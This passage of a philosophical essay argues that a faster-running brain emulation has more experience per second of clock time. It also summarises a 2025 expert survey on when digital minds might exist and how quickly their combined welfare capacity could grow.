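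Running the fast simulation twice gives another reason to regard the lives as equal. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. Suppose a slow run takes 40 years and a fast run takes 20. Two consecutive fast runs then take 40 years and contain two complete lives. If we measure by clock time, those two lives together contain only as much pleasure and pain as the one slow life. A defender of clock time can accept this without contradiction, but it is hard to believe.

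Measuring happiness by clock time also has strange consequences for spending. If Hanson is right that cost is proportional to speed, a happy emulation run at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per hour. It lives through less than four seconds in that hour, but its happiness counts as much as an hour of anyone else's at the same intensity. A donor could then produce a thousand times as much happiness for the same money by slowing happy emulations from human speed to a thousandth of it. It is more natural to think that this only makes the same experiences take longer.

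A defender of clock time has one way to avoid these results. Slowing a computer chip's clock lengthens the pauses between steps but doesn't slow the signals within each step. If the emulation is conscious only while the signals are travelling, the slow run has longer gaps but the same amount of conscious time, so the two lives are equal on both measures. Mogensen acknowledges that someone who believes experience comes in bursts might deny that the copies' pains take up different amounts of clock time. But the two measures would differ if engineers sped up the signals themselves, and shortening the pauses can speed up the emulation only until no pauses remain.

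These cases give good support to the view that speeding up an emulation increases its experience per second of clock time, and that the extra experience matters. The support comes largely from intuition, and there is no proof to offer someone who does not share it. The case is still stronger than the one for birds, because the fast and slow minds differ only in speed.

### What experts expected in 2025

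Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about the future of computer systems with subjective experience. The group included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important.

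The survey's "speed" forecasts were about how quickly the total welfare capacity of all digital minds would grow, not how fast each mind would run. For this question, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates suggested that within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much welfare capacity as a billion people. Companies could cause this growth by making many copies, even if each mind experienced time at the same rate as a person.

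Most participants doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined in the survey as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity, would contribute much to total welfare within the first ten years. An emulation running 2,000 times faster than a brain would qualify if we measured its capacity per hour of clock time and counted all its experienced time. The forecast is therefore more cautious than we might expect from the speeds Shulman and Bostrom consider likely, but they were describing what digital minds could eventually do with enough hardware, while the forecast covers only the first decade.

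The participants considered brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine learning systems to become the first digital minds. We can say how fast an emulation is running by comparing it with the original brain, but if the participants are right, the first artificial minds will have no original brain to compare them with.
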